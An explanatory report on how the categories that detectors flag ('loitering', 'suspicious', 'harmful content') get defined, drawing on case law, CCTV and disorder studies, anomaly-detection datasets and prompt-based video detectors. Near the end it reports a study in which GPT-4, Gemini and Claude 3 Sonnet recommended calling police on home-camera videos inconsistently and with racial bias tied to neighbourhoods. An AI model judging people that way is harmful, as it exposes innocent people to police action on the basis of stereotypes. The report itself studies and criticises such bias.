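# Who defines the target category in detectors of suspicious behaviour and harmful content

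## What a target category is and where it gets decided

In this report, a detector is software that flags some behaviour or content. A camera system in a railway station alerts staff to people who linger on a platform. A social media company's filter removes posts that count as harassment under the company's rules. A safety classifier, which is a model that labels a language model's inputs or outputs as allowed or not, blocks a request for help in making a weapon. Each detector's target category is the class of behaviour or content that somebody built it to flag.

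The usual names for these categories, "suspicious behaviour" and "harmful content", are contested terms because competent people with different values disagree about how to apply them. Yet people have to decide what counts before they can build a detector. In practice, several people make that decision at different stages, and many of them never meet.

### From examples to alerts

Most current detectors learn from examples. People collect footage or text, and annotators, who may be people or models doing a person's job, label each item, for example as "loitering" or "not loitering". Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union, says that obtaining such a labelled dataset is often the hardest part of the work. A training program then adjusts the detector's model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model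 gives each new item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alert or blocks the content if the score is above a threshold. Engineers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, and they use it both to train the detector and to test it on items they held back from training.

Some detectors do not learn what to flag. The surveillance system TriNetra (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained network to find people in the picture, but it flags behaviour using hand-written rules. Someone sets every limit in those rules as a configuration value.

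Engineers grade a detector by comparing its alerts with annotators' labels. Suppose 1,000 people cross a station forecourt in a day, annotators label 50 of them as loitering, and the detector flags 60.

| | Labelled loitering | Labelled not loitering |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 true positives | 20 false positives |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 930 true negatives |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of labelled cases that the detector catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The detector agrees with the labels on 97% of all passers-by, only slightly better than the 95% it would reach by never raising an alert. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so the right threshold depends on how much harm false alerts and missed cases each cause.

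Real figures can be much lower. In *Identifying Loitering Behavior with Trajectory Analysis*, Núñez, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several loitering detectors on thermal camera footage from a port. The best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reached a precision of 0.663 and a recall of 0.471. About a third of its alerts were for people the annotators had not labelled as loitering, and it missed more than half of the people they had labelled.

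"Correct", in all of these measures, means "agrees with the label". Nothing in the arithmetic touches the question whether the labels were right.

### How a detector can match its labels and miss the concept

Social scientists have terms for the gap between a concept and what people can observe, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought them to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. Many things people want to measure, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, are constructs, meaning that people cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from things they can observe. Operationalization is the step from the concept to something people can observe and label. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the concept. For example, income may stand in for socioeconomic status, and time spent standing still may stand in for "suspicious".

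Their clearest case comes from American healthcare. Hospitals wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest care needs, and many of the models used to find them defined the greatest needs as the highest costs. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still underestimate need, because a patient with poor access to care has lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for help were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Testing on held-back data would not have revealed this error, because the labels in that data were also costs.

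The model lacked construct validity, which is roughly the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and stress that it is a matter of degree, so no single test can certify it. Several of the aspects apply to a detector that flags people for staying too long in one place. They concern whether time in an area covers everything the client means by loitering, whether it also picks up something else, such as a late bus or having no home to go to, and what happens to the people flagged. Checking one detector against another can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two models of reoffending will probably agree if both use arrests as a proxy for crime, which makes their agreement falsely reassuring. Two loitering detectors that both rely on time in an area could agree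 for the same reason.

They add that no single operationalization is likely to capture a contested concept, which people understand in conflicting ways, so whoever measures one should state which understanding they have chosen. Otherwise a dispute about values can look like a technical one. Two managers can argue over whether a loitering limit should be ten minutes or fifteen when they really disagree about whether standing around in a public place is anyone's business. Some philosophers would go further and doubt that a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, has a neutral definition.

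Developers also choose some proxies because the data for them is already available. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turned vague goals into something a model could predict. The interviewees weighed validity against simplicity, cost, ease of prediction and reusability, and when one target proved too hard to predict, they replaced it with another. None of them worked on surveillance, but Transport for London (TfL) made a similar substitution when it tested video alerts at one Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, the project team wanted to detect acts of aggression but didn't have suitable training data, so it changed the trigger to "arms raised".

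### Six points at which "loitering" gets its meaning

In ordinary use, to loiter is to remain somewhere without an obvious purpose. Between that idea and a flagged person lie six decisions.

Somebody first has to decide that loiterers should be detected at all. A legislator may have done so by making loitering an offence. Otherwise the choice falls to the client who buys the system. TfL began with 77 possible uses for its cameras and cut them to 11 groups after talks with station staff and specialists. It kept loitering, under the heading of safeguarding, because it wanted to reach people at risk of suicide. Axis, a camera manufacturer, instead treats loiterers as a possible threat, and recommends its loitering software for office car parks and school yards after hours to help prevent vandalism and break-ins.

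The written definition comes next, and in video the vendor usually supplies it. On a platform, the equivalent text is the policy, which a policy team writes. The Axis manual defines loitering as people, vehicles or other objects moving around inside an area for too long. This definition leaves out purpose, which is central to the ordinary idea of loitering, presumably because no camera can record it. Núñez and colleagues found no agreed definition in the research literature and wrote a taxonomy with four subcategories: sitting for a long time, wandering aimlessly in a small area, following an odd path such as a zigzag or a circle, and standing still. Sometimes a government writes the definition instead. The Home Office's *i-LIDS user guide*, which accompanies a British government library of test footage, specifies the events on which a vendor's system must raise an alarm, such as a vehicle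 parked in a marked zone for more than 60 seconds.

Annotators then apply the definition to actual people. Núñez and colleagues labelled 19,737 trajectories, each the path of a tracked person through a clip, and marked 19.56% of them as loitering. They concede that a person who keeps changing direction in a confined space might be searching for something or waiting for someone. A low-resolution thermal clip with one frame per second often doesn't show which, so the annotator guesses, and the guess becomes ground truth. Researchers can measure how often annotators make the same guess. The clips also last only two minutes, so nobody in the dataset stays in view long enough to reach TfL's shortest limit for loitering, which was ten minutes.

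When several annotators label the same item, someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns their answers into one label. Suppose three annotators watch a man pace outside a closed shop, and two of them call it loitering. He is a positive example if the majority decides, but a negative one if the rule requires unanimity. The engineer who assembles the dataset usually chooses the rule, and the choice tends to leave no trace because the outvoted answer is discarded. Subcategories can also be lost. Núñez and colleagues gave each trajectory a single yes-or-no label, so a person dozing on a bench and a person circling a parked car have the same label in training.

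The engineer also sets the threshold, unless the vendor leaves it to whoever installs the camera, as Axis does. The installer draws the area, enters the time limit and chooses between two clocks. An individual clock follows each person and resets when that person leaves the area, so someone who stepped out every few minutes could avoid ever triggering it. A group clock times the area as a whole and resets only after the area has been empty for a while, so on a busy pavement it could presumably raise an alarm when no one is lingering. At Willesden Green, TfL agreed limits with its safeguarding leads of ten minutes in a designated safeguarding area and fifteen in the ticket hall. It based some of its safeguarding time limits on behaviour that had preceded suicide attempts on the network. The two loitering triggers produced 433 and 20 alerts, totals that include staged tests.

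The guard, or whoever else receives the alert, is the last to influence the target category. Supervisors at Willesden Green could mark an alert as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid, and their reactions changed what the system looked for. The litter detector was very accurate, but its alerts about abandoned newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff so much that TfL switched it off. The detector for tailgating, meaning two people passing a ticket gate together, picked up parents with small children. Those alerts fit the original definition, but the project team marked them invalid and reconfigured the system to ignore anyone shorter than the gate, in effect rewriting the definition.

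The people who respond can also use a label as a starting point. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 logs from cameras made by the American company Flock. The logs show police using loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot.

### One word, two detectors

In *I-SAFE*, Nikouei, Chen and colleagues (2019) define loitering as moving back and forth around one spot. They drew up their rules with campus police officers, who said that a person with a destination walks fairly straight and at a reasonable pace. The software therefore counts changes of speed and direction, and more changes mean a higher probability of loitering. A long stay in one place is a supporting sign, the hour and location matter, and the presence of other people lowers suspicion. The officers also judge people by clothing and appearance, but the designers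 left these out to limit profiling.

In TriNetra, Bhise and colleagues define loitering as staying nearly still. Their system flags a person who moves less than one hundredth of their height in the image per frame for 150 consecutive frames, or six seconds at 25 frames a second, a common camera rate. Walking to and fro triggers a separate flag called pacing.

The two systems can disagree about who is loitering. Suppose a woman stands against a wall in a crowd, reading her phone for a minute, and a man who has dropped his keys walks up and down an otherwise empty car park at night. TriNetra would flag the woman for loitering and the man only for pacing. Under the I-SAFE rules, the man looks like a loiterer and the woman hardly does. This disagreement doesn't mean that either system has malfunctioned, since each could score perfectly against labels written to its own definition.

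A shared set of labels does not remove the problem. Núñez and colleagues ran several geometric rules over the same trajectories, with limits tuned on the same labels. Three of the rules measured the size of the area around a person's path. Most of the trajectories these three flagged were not ones the annotators had labelled as loitering, even though area seems a reasonable measure of it. Their precision was between 0.129 and 0.159, whereas flagging people at random would have given about 0.20, since 19.56% of the trajectories carried the loitering label.

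### Three domains

Building any detector of this kind involves the same six decisions, but different people make them. In video analytics, the concept often comes from public law or a public client, such as a police force or transport authority, while a private vendor writes the working definition.

Online platforms employ policy teams and write their own rules on harmful content, subject to duties under laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Legislatures therefore shape part of the category, and companies decide the rest. The measurement problem is the same as with cameras. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats the toxicity of language and the health of an online community as constructs that nobody can observe directly.

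For language models, the target category is defined mostly by the developer's own policy. The company that trains the model commonly also writes the taxonomy of harms, commissions the labels and sets the threshold, so it makes most of the six decisions. Often another language model does the labelling. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, where the developer has to establish that the judging model's labels track the concept before using them to grade anything else.

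## What "disorderly" and "suspicious" mean in law and to human observers

Police used the words "suspicious", "disorderly" and "loitering" long before anyone wrote software to detect such behaviour. American courts have struck down laws that relied on these words, and sociologists have observed how people apply them. A designer who uses one of them as a target category takes on its legal problems, and how the category is applied will also depend on the habits of the people who label the footage and answer the alerts.

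### Two laws that failed

Jacksonville, Florida, once made it a crime to be a vagrant. Its ordinance had a long list of vagrants, including "habitual loafers", "common night walkers" and people who strolled from place to place "without any lawful purpose or object". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned eight people a local court had convicted under it. Four of them had been driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and the police charged them with "prowling by auto", an offence the ordinance didn't contain. Officers charged another defendant's companion with loitering because he was standing in a driveway, though they admitted they had ordered him to stand there.

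The U.S. Supreme Court held the ordinance void for vagueness. An ordinary person could not tell from the text what was forbidden, since it could cover innocent conduct such as sleepless people walking at night or golf club members spending a lot of time where alcohol is served. The text also set no standard for the police, who could use it against anyone who displeased them. The justices added that a law telling police to arrest all "suspicious" persons would also be unconstitutional. At the time, American police forces were reporting about 83,000 arrests a year for "suspicion".

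Chicago passed a narrower ordinance in 1992. An officer who saw a group loitering in a public place, and reasonably believed that at least one of them belonged to a street gang, had to order them all to leave. Anyone who disobeyed committed an offence. The ordinance defined "loiter" as "to remain in any one place with no apparent purpose". In three years the police issued over 89,000 orders to leave and arrested over 42,000 people. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999).

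Three U.S. Supreme Court justices criticised the phrase "no apparent purpose" in the ordinance's definition. Justice Stevens asked whether a woman who keeps checking her watch and looking down the street has an apparent purpose. In separate opinions, Justice O'Connor pointed out that anyone standing on a street has some purpose, even if it is only to stand there, so the officer ends up choosing which purposes are acceptable, and Justice Breyer thought the officer had to read the phrase as "no apparent purpose except for" something, and fill in the blank. The ordinance was also meant to cover gang members who stand on a corner to show that they control it, but on a literal reading it didn't, because they have an apparent purpose.

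Six justices agreed that the ordinance left too much to the officer's judgment, and the Court decided the case on that ground. Only three relied on lack of notice to the public. The vagueness doctrine doesn't directly govern camera alerts, because an alert doesn't convict anyone, but an annotator or a guard is similarly left to decide what counts as suspicious.

Stevens also indicated what could have saved the law. State courts had upheld loitering laws that added a second specific element, such as an overt act or evidence of criminal intent, and had consistently rejected laws without one. O'Connor suggested reading "loiter" as remaining in a place with no apparent purpose other than to control an area, intimidate others from entering it or conceal illegal activity. Her version is more definite, but the officer still has to infer intent. Breyer quoted an earlier case that listed conduct a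 city can simply ban, including blocking pavements, obstructing traffic and dropping litter. Loitering software with a ten-minute limit also applies a definite rule, though not necessarily a neutral one. The rule is definite because it ignores purpose, and it has no second element.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, saw no vagueness problem. He argued that police may order a crowd away from a road accident, and that an order to move on was a minor burden for residents who felt like prisoners in their own homes. He and the majority disagreed more about how far to trust an officer's judgment when residents want help than about the meaning of "loitering".

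### Suspicion that an officer explains afterwards

The law lets police act on suspicion without a list of suspicious acts. In *Terry v. Ohio (1968)*, reprinted by LibreTexts, a Cleveland detective named Martin McFadden noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say why he first noticed them, only that "they didn't look right to me at the time". He watched for ten to twelve minutes as they took turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, about a dozen times between them. Suspecting a robbery, he stopped them and a third man, patted down their clothes and found two guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search.

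Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, a teaching text, reprints the Court's test for what lawyers call reasonable suspicion. A hunch isn't enough, and the officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. A judge can then ask whether a person of reasonable caution would have thought the action appropriate.

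This standard depends on context in a way that no fixed definition could. Looking into a shop window once or twice is innocent. When people did it about twelve times, conferring on the corner after each trip, Detective McFadden, who had patrolled those streets for 30 years, had grounds for suspicion that he could explain. Chicago's officers could arrest people for disobeying an order based on an unexplained judgment, whereas McFadden could only stop people and search them for weapons, and he had to justify doing so. A guard who gets only a score from a detector, such as 0.87, has very little to justify acting on it, because the score can't be checked in the way that a report of someone walking past the same window twelve times can.

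The safeguard has gaps. Judges mostly enforce it by excluding evidence, which the Court conceded does nothing to restrain police who have no interest in prosecuting. Justice Douglas, the only dissenter, feared that police would be able to seize anyone whose looks they disliked. McFadden also did not have to justify his first impression that the two men didn't look right, because watching people in the street is neither a search nor a seizure. Picking out people to watch on this basis is most of a camera operator's job.

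### Whom camera operators watched

In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong report on 592 hours that observers spent shadowing 25 operators in three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. One city's code of practice promised that operators would not deliberately monitor people going about their daily business. Elsewhere, guards could track only people who were acting suspiciously, but neither codes nor training defined the term. The observers recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", cases in which an operator watched someone for more than a minute or in which the police or another outsider asked for the surveillance.

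Men were the main target in 93% of cases, teenagers in 39% and black people in 31%. Norris and Armstrong estimate that operators watched black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would predict. About 30% of surveillances concerned crime and 22% disorder, but the largest group, 36%, had "no obvious reason", meaning that the person had done nothing to prompt suspicion and wasn't a known offender. That share varied a great deal depending on who was being watched.

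| Person watched | Share watched for "no obvious reason" |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| Over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

These figures are higher than the overall 36%, probably because they exclude surveillances in which the observers identified no particular person. The coding was generous to the operators, because a youth crouching beside a car counted as crime-related even if he turned out to be tying his shoelaces.

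When operators explained their choices, they cited hoods, baseball caps and a way of walking they associated with petty criminals. The walk could be head up and back straight, or chin down and shuffling, so it ruled out almost nobody. In *The suspicious eye*, a shorter account, Norris and Armstrong add that operators also targeted people who looked lost or confused. In one case, two operators saw a young black man exchange a high five and took it for a drug deal. They trained a camera on the clothes shop he entered, expecting him to run out with stolen goods, but he worked there as a sales assistant.

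The police also helped define who counted as suspicious before any operator looked at a screen. At one site, the police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts that black youths were the priority target. At another, a police liaison officer ruled out using the cameras for traffic offences to avoid spoiling the town centre's "feel-good" factor for shoppers.

Norris and Armstrong dispute the explanation that operators were just watching the groups most likely to offend. They argue that crime statistics partly reflect whom the police choose to watch, and that black people made up 32% of those watched but 9% of those arrested. The arrest comparison is weak because, according to The Independent, the study saw only about 20 arrests, so 9% is roughly two people. The population comparison is also imperfect, since the people on a high street at midnight are not a cross-section of the town.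 The figures on stated reasons are better evidence that operators often picked people by type, because they don't depend on either comparison.

### A checklist for airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, gave its behaviour detection officers a written list of signs of stress, fear or deception. Each sign was worth points, and, like an automated detector with a threshold, the officers referred a passenger for extra screening when the total exceeded a set number.

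The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013). It found that 21 of the 25 officers it interviewed considered some indicators subjective, and that referral rates differed significantly between airports. It also cited reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people's accuracy at detecting deception from behaviour was the same as or slightly better than chance.

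The TSA revised its list to 36 indicators and cited 178 sources in support. In a second review, in 2017, the GAO judged that 175 of those sources gave no valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support. The TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 indicators. Those indicators may still be useful, but an annotator could apply such a list with perfect consistency without anyone knowing whether the resulting labels were related to danger.

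### Measured and perceived disorder

"Disorderly" ought to be easier to define than "suspicious", because anyone can see litter and graffiti. The "broken windows" theory, which holds that minor disorder leads to serious crime if left alone, assumes that people who look at the same street see the same disorder. *Seeing Disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2004) tested this assumption by examining how closely people's perceptions follow what is on the street.

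*Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2005) draws on 1995 interviews with more than 3,500 adults in Chicago. Interviewers asked whether litter, graffiti, vacant houses, public drinking, drug selling and groups loitering were a big problem in their neighbourhood, somewhat of a problem or not a problem. Over the same period, researchers drove very slowly down every street in almost 500 census block groups, which averaged about 1,300 residents each, and filmed both sides. Trained observers coded a random sample of the tapes under explicit rules to measure disorder independently of residents' opinions. Figures for poverty, ethnic composition and violent crime came from census and police data.

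Measured disorder accounted for 73% of the variation between neighbourhoods in how much disorder residents perceived. But when Sampson and Raudenbush added neighbourhood composition to the model, perceived disorder rose with the shares of poor families, black residents and Latino residents. The link between measured physical disorder and perceived disorder disappeared, and the link for social disorder fell by half. Roughly speaking, if two neighbourhoods had the same rubbish on the pavement, residents would report more disorder in the one with more black residents.

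Respondents of every ethnic group, including black people, perceived more disorder where the share of black residents was higher, so personal hostility towards another group doesn't explain this well. Within a single block group, black residents reported less disorder than their white neighbours did. White and Latino residents gave similar answers until about a quarter of the neighbourhood was black. Above that share, Latino residents reported increasingly more disorder than white residents did. Sampson and Raudenbush think people fill in what they can't observe with a widely shared stereotype.

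Residents may have known about disorder that the cameras missed, since filming ran from seven in the morning to seven in the evening and much drinking and drug selling happens later. To check this, the researchers used a 2002 survey of 725 community leaders who worked in these neighbourhoods but lived elsewhere. The share of black residents still predicted how much disorder the leaders perceived, after accounting for both the measured disorder and the residents' own reports. Inside knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the seven-year gap between the two surveys weakens the check and no study of this kind can exclude every unmeasured difference between neighbourhoods.

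### How impressions became training data

A dataset can record perceptions like these directly. Place Pulse, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors two street images side by side and asked which place looked safer. Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013), in *The Collaborative Image of The City*, collected 208,738 votes on safety and two other questions from 7,872 people in 91 countries.

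Naik, Philipoom and colleagues (2014) then used the safety votes to train a model, described in *Streetscore*. They turned the pairwise votes into a score for each image with a ranking algorithm of the type that rates players from their game results. The model learned to predict that score from colours, textures and shapes in about 3,000 images of New York and Boston. They ran it on about a million images from 21 American cities to map perceived safety.

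*Streetscore* accurately describes what it predicts as "perceived" safety. The labels record which street looked safer to strangers on a website, and nobody asked them why. If the voters, like Chicago's residents, drew on ideas about who lives on a street, the model has learned to imitate that too. Salesses and colleagues did find that these impressions correlated with homicides in New York, even after allowing for income. But readers can easily mistake a map of where strangers feel uneasy for a map of where people are in danger, particularly once someone shortens the label to "safety".

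Naik later worked on detecting a plainer target, visible trash. In *Systematic Social Observation at Scale*, Hwang and Naik (2023) had online workers label trash in street images, then trained a model to find it in millions of images of Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles taken between 2007 and 2020. The estimates were highly reliable. They correlated with only some of the demographic characteristics the researchers expected, and the pattern differed between cities. Someone still has to decide that trash is worth counting, but a reader who doubts a label can check it against the image.

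### What observers agree on

Some disorder is obvious to everyone, and a defender of the word could fairly say that philosophers and judges overemphasize the hard cases. The Chicago figures partly support this. Residents' perceptions followed measured disorder closely before composition was added to the model, and trained observers could record physical conditions using rules that others could repeat. People agree most easily about things that stay in place and don't require guessing anyone's intentions, such as litter, graffiti, abandoned cars and boarded-up buildings. It is probably harder for them to agree on whether a group of teenagers is loitering or waiting for a bus.

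Even for litter, people agree more readily on whether it is present than on whether it is a problem. The survey asked whether each item was a problem, and neighbours on the same blocks gave different answers. Sampson and Raudenbush suggest that people who have lived with more disorder need to see more of it before they call it a problem. A designer can therefore expect the same annotators, looking at the same images, to label "litter present" consistently and "disorderly street" much less consistently.

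Even violence did not draw a consistent response in the British study. Norris and Armstrong report that one night an operator and police staff watched a couple argue in the street until the man struck the woman and she stumbled. Nobody sent an officer, then or afterwards, although lesser assaults between men outside nightclubs led to arrests.

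## How video systems define suspicious behaviour

A control room operator can act on an impression without putting it into words, but the people who build and install detection software have to specify what it should detect. They can write geometric rules, collect labelled examples of named events, train a model on ordinary footage and flag whatever departs from it, or describe the event in a text prompt. Who decides what counts as suspicious depends on the method, and some of these people would not describe their work as defining suspicious behaviour.

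### Rules about zones, directions and time

The loitering rules of TriNetra and Axis are geometric. In a typical system of this kind, the software draws a box around each person in a frame and links the boxes from frame to frame into a path. The installer draws a zone on the picture, and a person counts as inside it when the bottom of their box, roughly where their feet are, is within the zone. Dwell time is the number of frames the person has spent inside, divided by the frame rate. At 25 frames a second, a ten-minute limit is 15,000 frames. To detect people moving the wrong way, the installer draws an arrow, and the software raises an alert when the direction of someone's path differs from the arrow's by more than a set angle, such as 90 degrees.

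The vendor decides which quantities the system can measure. The client or installer decides where to draw the lines and how long a person can stay before it counts as suspicious. An "intrusion" is a person whose feet are inside an outline, and the same rule works whether the outline surrounds an electricity substation or a row of benches. Anyone with access to the settings can read the definition, which helps in a dispute, but the settings don't record the reasons for choosing it.

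### Event classes and where the examples come from

Paths and timers are little use for detecting a robbery, so engineers train a network on example clips instead. Someone first lists the event classes, and so decides which events the system can report. Others then find and label clips of each class, and their choice of clips determines what the network learns to recognise as that class.

UCF-Crime, a widely used dataset that researchers at the University of Central Florida released in 2018, has 13 classes: abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accidents, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. The researchers chose them for their effect on public safety. Most are crimes, but a road accident may involve no crime, and an arrest is a police action, usually lawful, against someone no court has yet convicted. A network trained to separate all 13 classes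 from normal footage will learn to give high scores to whatever arrests look like on camera, such as uniforms and a person held against a car. This makes sense if the system is meant to flag anything a guard would want to see, but much less if the buyer expects it to detect crime.

The researchers trained ten annotators to search for clips on YouTube and LiveLeak, a now defunct video site, using phrases such as "car crash" in several languages. So the person who uploaded and titled a clip was often the first to label it. The annotators discarded edited footage, pranks, news reports, handheld recordings, compilations, and any clip in which the anomaly was unclear. That left 950 anomalous videos, to which the researchers added 950 normal ones.

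Discarding the unclear clips is reasonable if the aim is a clean dataset, but it removes the cases people would disagree about. Two young men shoving each other outside a bar might be fighting or just playing around, and a clip like that would probably have been discarded. A good score on UCF-Crime shows that a detector can detect events the annotators found obvious.

Each training video has one label for the whole clip, even if the assault lasts ten seconds of a four-minute recording. The original training method divides every video into 32 segments and trains the network to score the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video above the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. Because the labels don't mark which seconds contain the assault, the network may learn to respond to something that merely accompanies assaults in the collection, such as a dim street. For the test videos, several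 annotators marked when each event began and ended, and the researchers averaged these times. If one annotator thought a fight began with the first insult and another with the first punch, the ground truth start time falls between the two.

### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection appears to remove the need for a definition. Engineers train a model only on ordinary footage, and the system flags whatever the model handles badly. In one common version the model learns to predict each frame from the few before it, and the anomaly score is the size of its error:

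s(t) = ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖²

Here x(t) is the real frame at time t, as a list of pixel values, and x̂(t) is the predicted one. To get the score, the software subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. Suppose that quiet frames of a footpath usually score between 2 and 6, and the engineer sets the threshold at 10. If a cyclist rides through faster than anyone in the training footage, the prediction puts the bicycle in the wrong place, the score rises to 14, and the system raises an alert.

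Whoever chooses a video system's training footage can define what it treats as suspicious without writing down a definition. For the UCSD Pedestrian dataset, researchers at the University of California, San Diego filmed campus walkways from a fixed camera above them. The training clips contain only pedestrians. The events the researchers labelled as anomalies in the test clips include cyclists, skaters, small carts, a few people in wheelchairs, and people walking across the path or on the grass beside it.

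None of these events was staged. Cyclists and skaters used the walkway often enough to fill a test set, so "normal" in this dataset means what the camera saw after the researchers had set aside the footage with wheels in it. A detector therefore earns a true positive for flagging a wheelchair user and is penalised for a missed anomaly if it ignores them.

The researchers were studying whether software could detect departures from a pattern, and a bicycle on a footpath is a convenient example because nobody has to act it out. In that setting, "anomaly" means roughly "unlike the training clips". This becomes a problem when someone sells or installs the same method as a detector of suspicious behaviour, because a reader of the brochure has no reason to expect that the benchmark counted flagging disabled people as correct.

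ShanghaiTech Campus, a later dataset that covers 13 scenes at a Chinese university, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. It has more than 270,000 training frames and 130 abnormal events, which include chasing and brawling as well as bicycles on walkways. Fights and bicycles have little in common except that neither appears in the training footage, so a buyer can't tell from a single average score over both how well the detector finds fights.

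Treating rarity as a sign of danger also misses harmful behaviour that is common. If people sell drugs in an underpass every evening during the weeks of filming, the model learns to predict drug dealing and gives it a low anomaly score. Ahn, Jo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AnyAnomaly* that a model which relies on learned normal patterns works poorly in new environments, so users have to retrain it or build another for each one. That takes expertise, expensive hardware and a lot of footage, so in practice the client depends on the vendor to define what is normal in the client's own building.

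### Typing the definition

Ahn and colleagues propose letting the user write the definition instead. The user types a description of the abnormal event, such as "a bicycle on the footpath", and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, answers questions about whether the video shows it. The system turns the answers into scores for the frames. The model doesn't need retraining, so a guard could in principle change the target category between shifts. Ahn and colleagues reported the best results to date on one benchmark, UBnormal, and better generalisation across datasets than the methods they compared it with.

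*Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025) proposes giving the detector a definition of "abnormal" as an input instead of fixing it during training. A conventional detector estimates P(Y | V), the probability of the label Y ("abnormal" or "normal") given the video V. But the definition, Z, changes with culture, policy and place, and the right label for the same video may change with it. For example, a person without a face mask in a hospital corridor would have been abnormal in 2020 and normal a few years later. The paper therefore proposes estimating P(Y | V, Z), the probability of the label given both the video and the definition.

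Defining suspicious behaviour in the prompt relies on the assumption that the video and the definition together determine the label. That is plausible for a definition such as "a person tries the handles of three parked cars", but it fails for "a person behaves suspiciously near parked cars", because two people can watch the same clip, read the same words and still disagree about whether the behaviour is suspicious.

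Vision-language models also work better with plain descriptions of actions. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) compares prompts of different detail on the crime scenes in UCF-Crime. Abstract labels for an anomaly give a model little to match against the picture, whereas concrete actions such as "punching" led it to the correct answer. A user who wants good results therefore has an incentive to replace "suspicious" with a list of visible actions. The person who writes that list is operationalizing the term, and may be a guard with no training in measurement.

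*ESOM* (2026), a system for live video, uses a language model to convert the user's free-text definition into a structured table. The table gives each category a positive definition, a negative definition (what does not count) and a rule for when the event starts and stops. The system repeats the conversion only when the user changes the definition. The table probably helps when the request is clear, since it spells out things the user meant but didn't type. But if the user types "loitering", the model decides whether waiting for a bus is an exception. A user who wants to control the category would have to read the table and correct it before switching the system on.

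A detector may also not closely follow the definition it receives, a problem that *Rethinking Open-world Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls "definition blindness". Suppose the user asks for fires, and the test footage is mostly empty corridors with a few fires. A detector that gives high scores to anything dramatic will rank the fires above the corridors and get an excellent result without using the word "fire". Most frames in the benchmarks the paper examined are normal, so a detector can do well on them even if its ranking hardly changes with the definition.

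A better test uses clips that contain two anomalous events, such as a fire and a fight. The tester prompts for each event in turn and checks whether the named event gets the higher score. A change in the scores isn't enough, because new wording can shift them without favouring the right event. *Rethinking Open-world Video Anomaly Detection* recommends reporting how well a detector follows the prompt separately from its ordinary detection accuracy. The paper's evidence is limited because natural footage with two such events is scarce and all its definitions stay close to events in existing benchmarks. Even so, a buyer can't tell from a conventional accuracy figure alone whether the detector follows the text prompt.

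Models can judge similar situations inconsistently when a prompt asks for a judgment without supplying a standard. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet would recommend calling the police over videos from Amazon Ring home cameras. They compared the recommendations with the activity in each video, the skin tone and gender of the people in it, and the characteristics of the neighbourhood. The recommendations did not match whether a crime was taking place, and they were biased in ways that depended on the neighbourhood's racial make-up. Jain and colleagues use the term "norm inconsistency" for a model applying different norms to similar situations. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the results provide little evidence about current ones, but the pattern resembles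 the one Sampson and Raudenbush found in Chicago residents' reports of disorder.

### France's list of eight events

Engineers, installers and clients usually make these choices, and they rarely have to explain them in public. In France, however, the parliament, the data protection regulator and the constitutional court have all argued about what algorithms may look for in footage of public places, and much of the argument is on record.

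Towns including Nice and Marseille had acquired video analytics before any statute covered it. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), an official assessment of the trial that followed, reports that in July 2022 the regulator, CNIL, argued that software for detecting "suspicious" or criminal behaviour changed both the degree and the nature of street surveillance. CNIL said that only a specific law, passed after democratic debate, could settle whether such software was legitimate, and it did not want unconnected local projects to settle the question instead.

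Before the Paris Olympics, the French Parliament authorised a trial of algorithmic video surveillance until 31 March 2025. Article 10 of the Act of 19 May 2023 let police and transport operators run algorithms on camera footage to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could only detect "predetermined events" likely to present or reveal those risks, and only in real time. The Act banned facial recognition and biometric identification, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. CNIL (2024) later pointed out that uses outside this scope would need another law.

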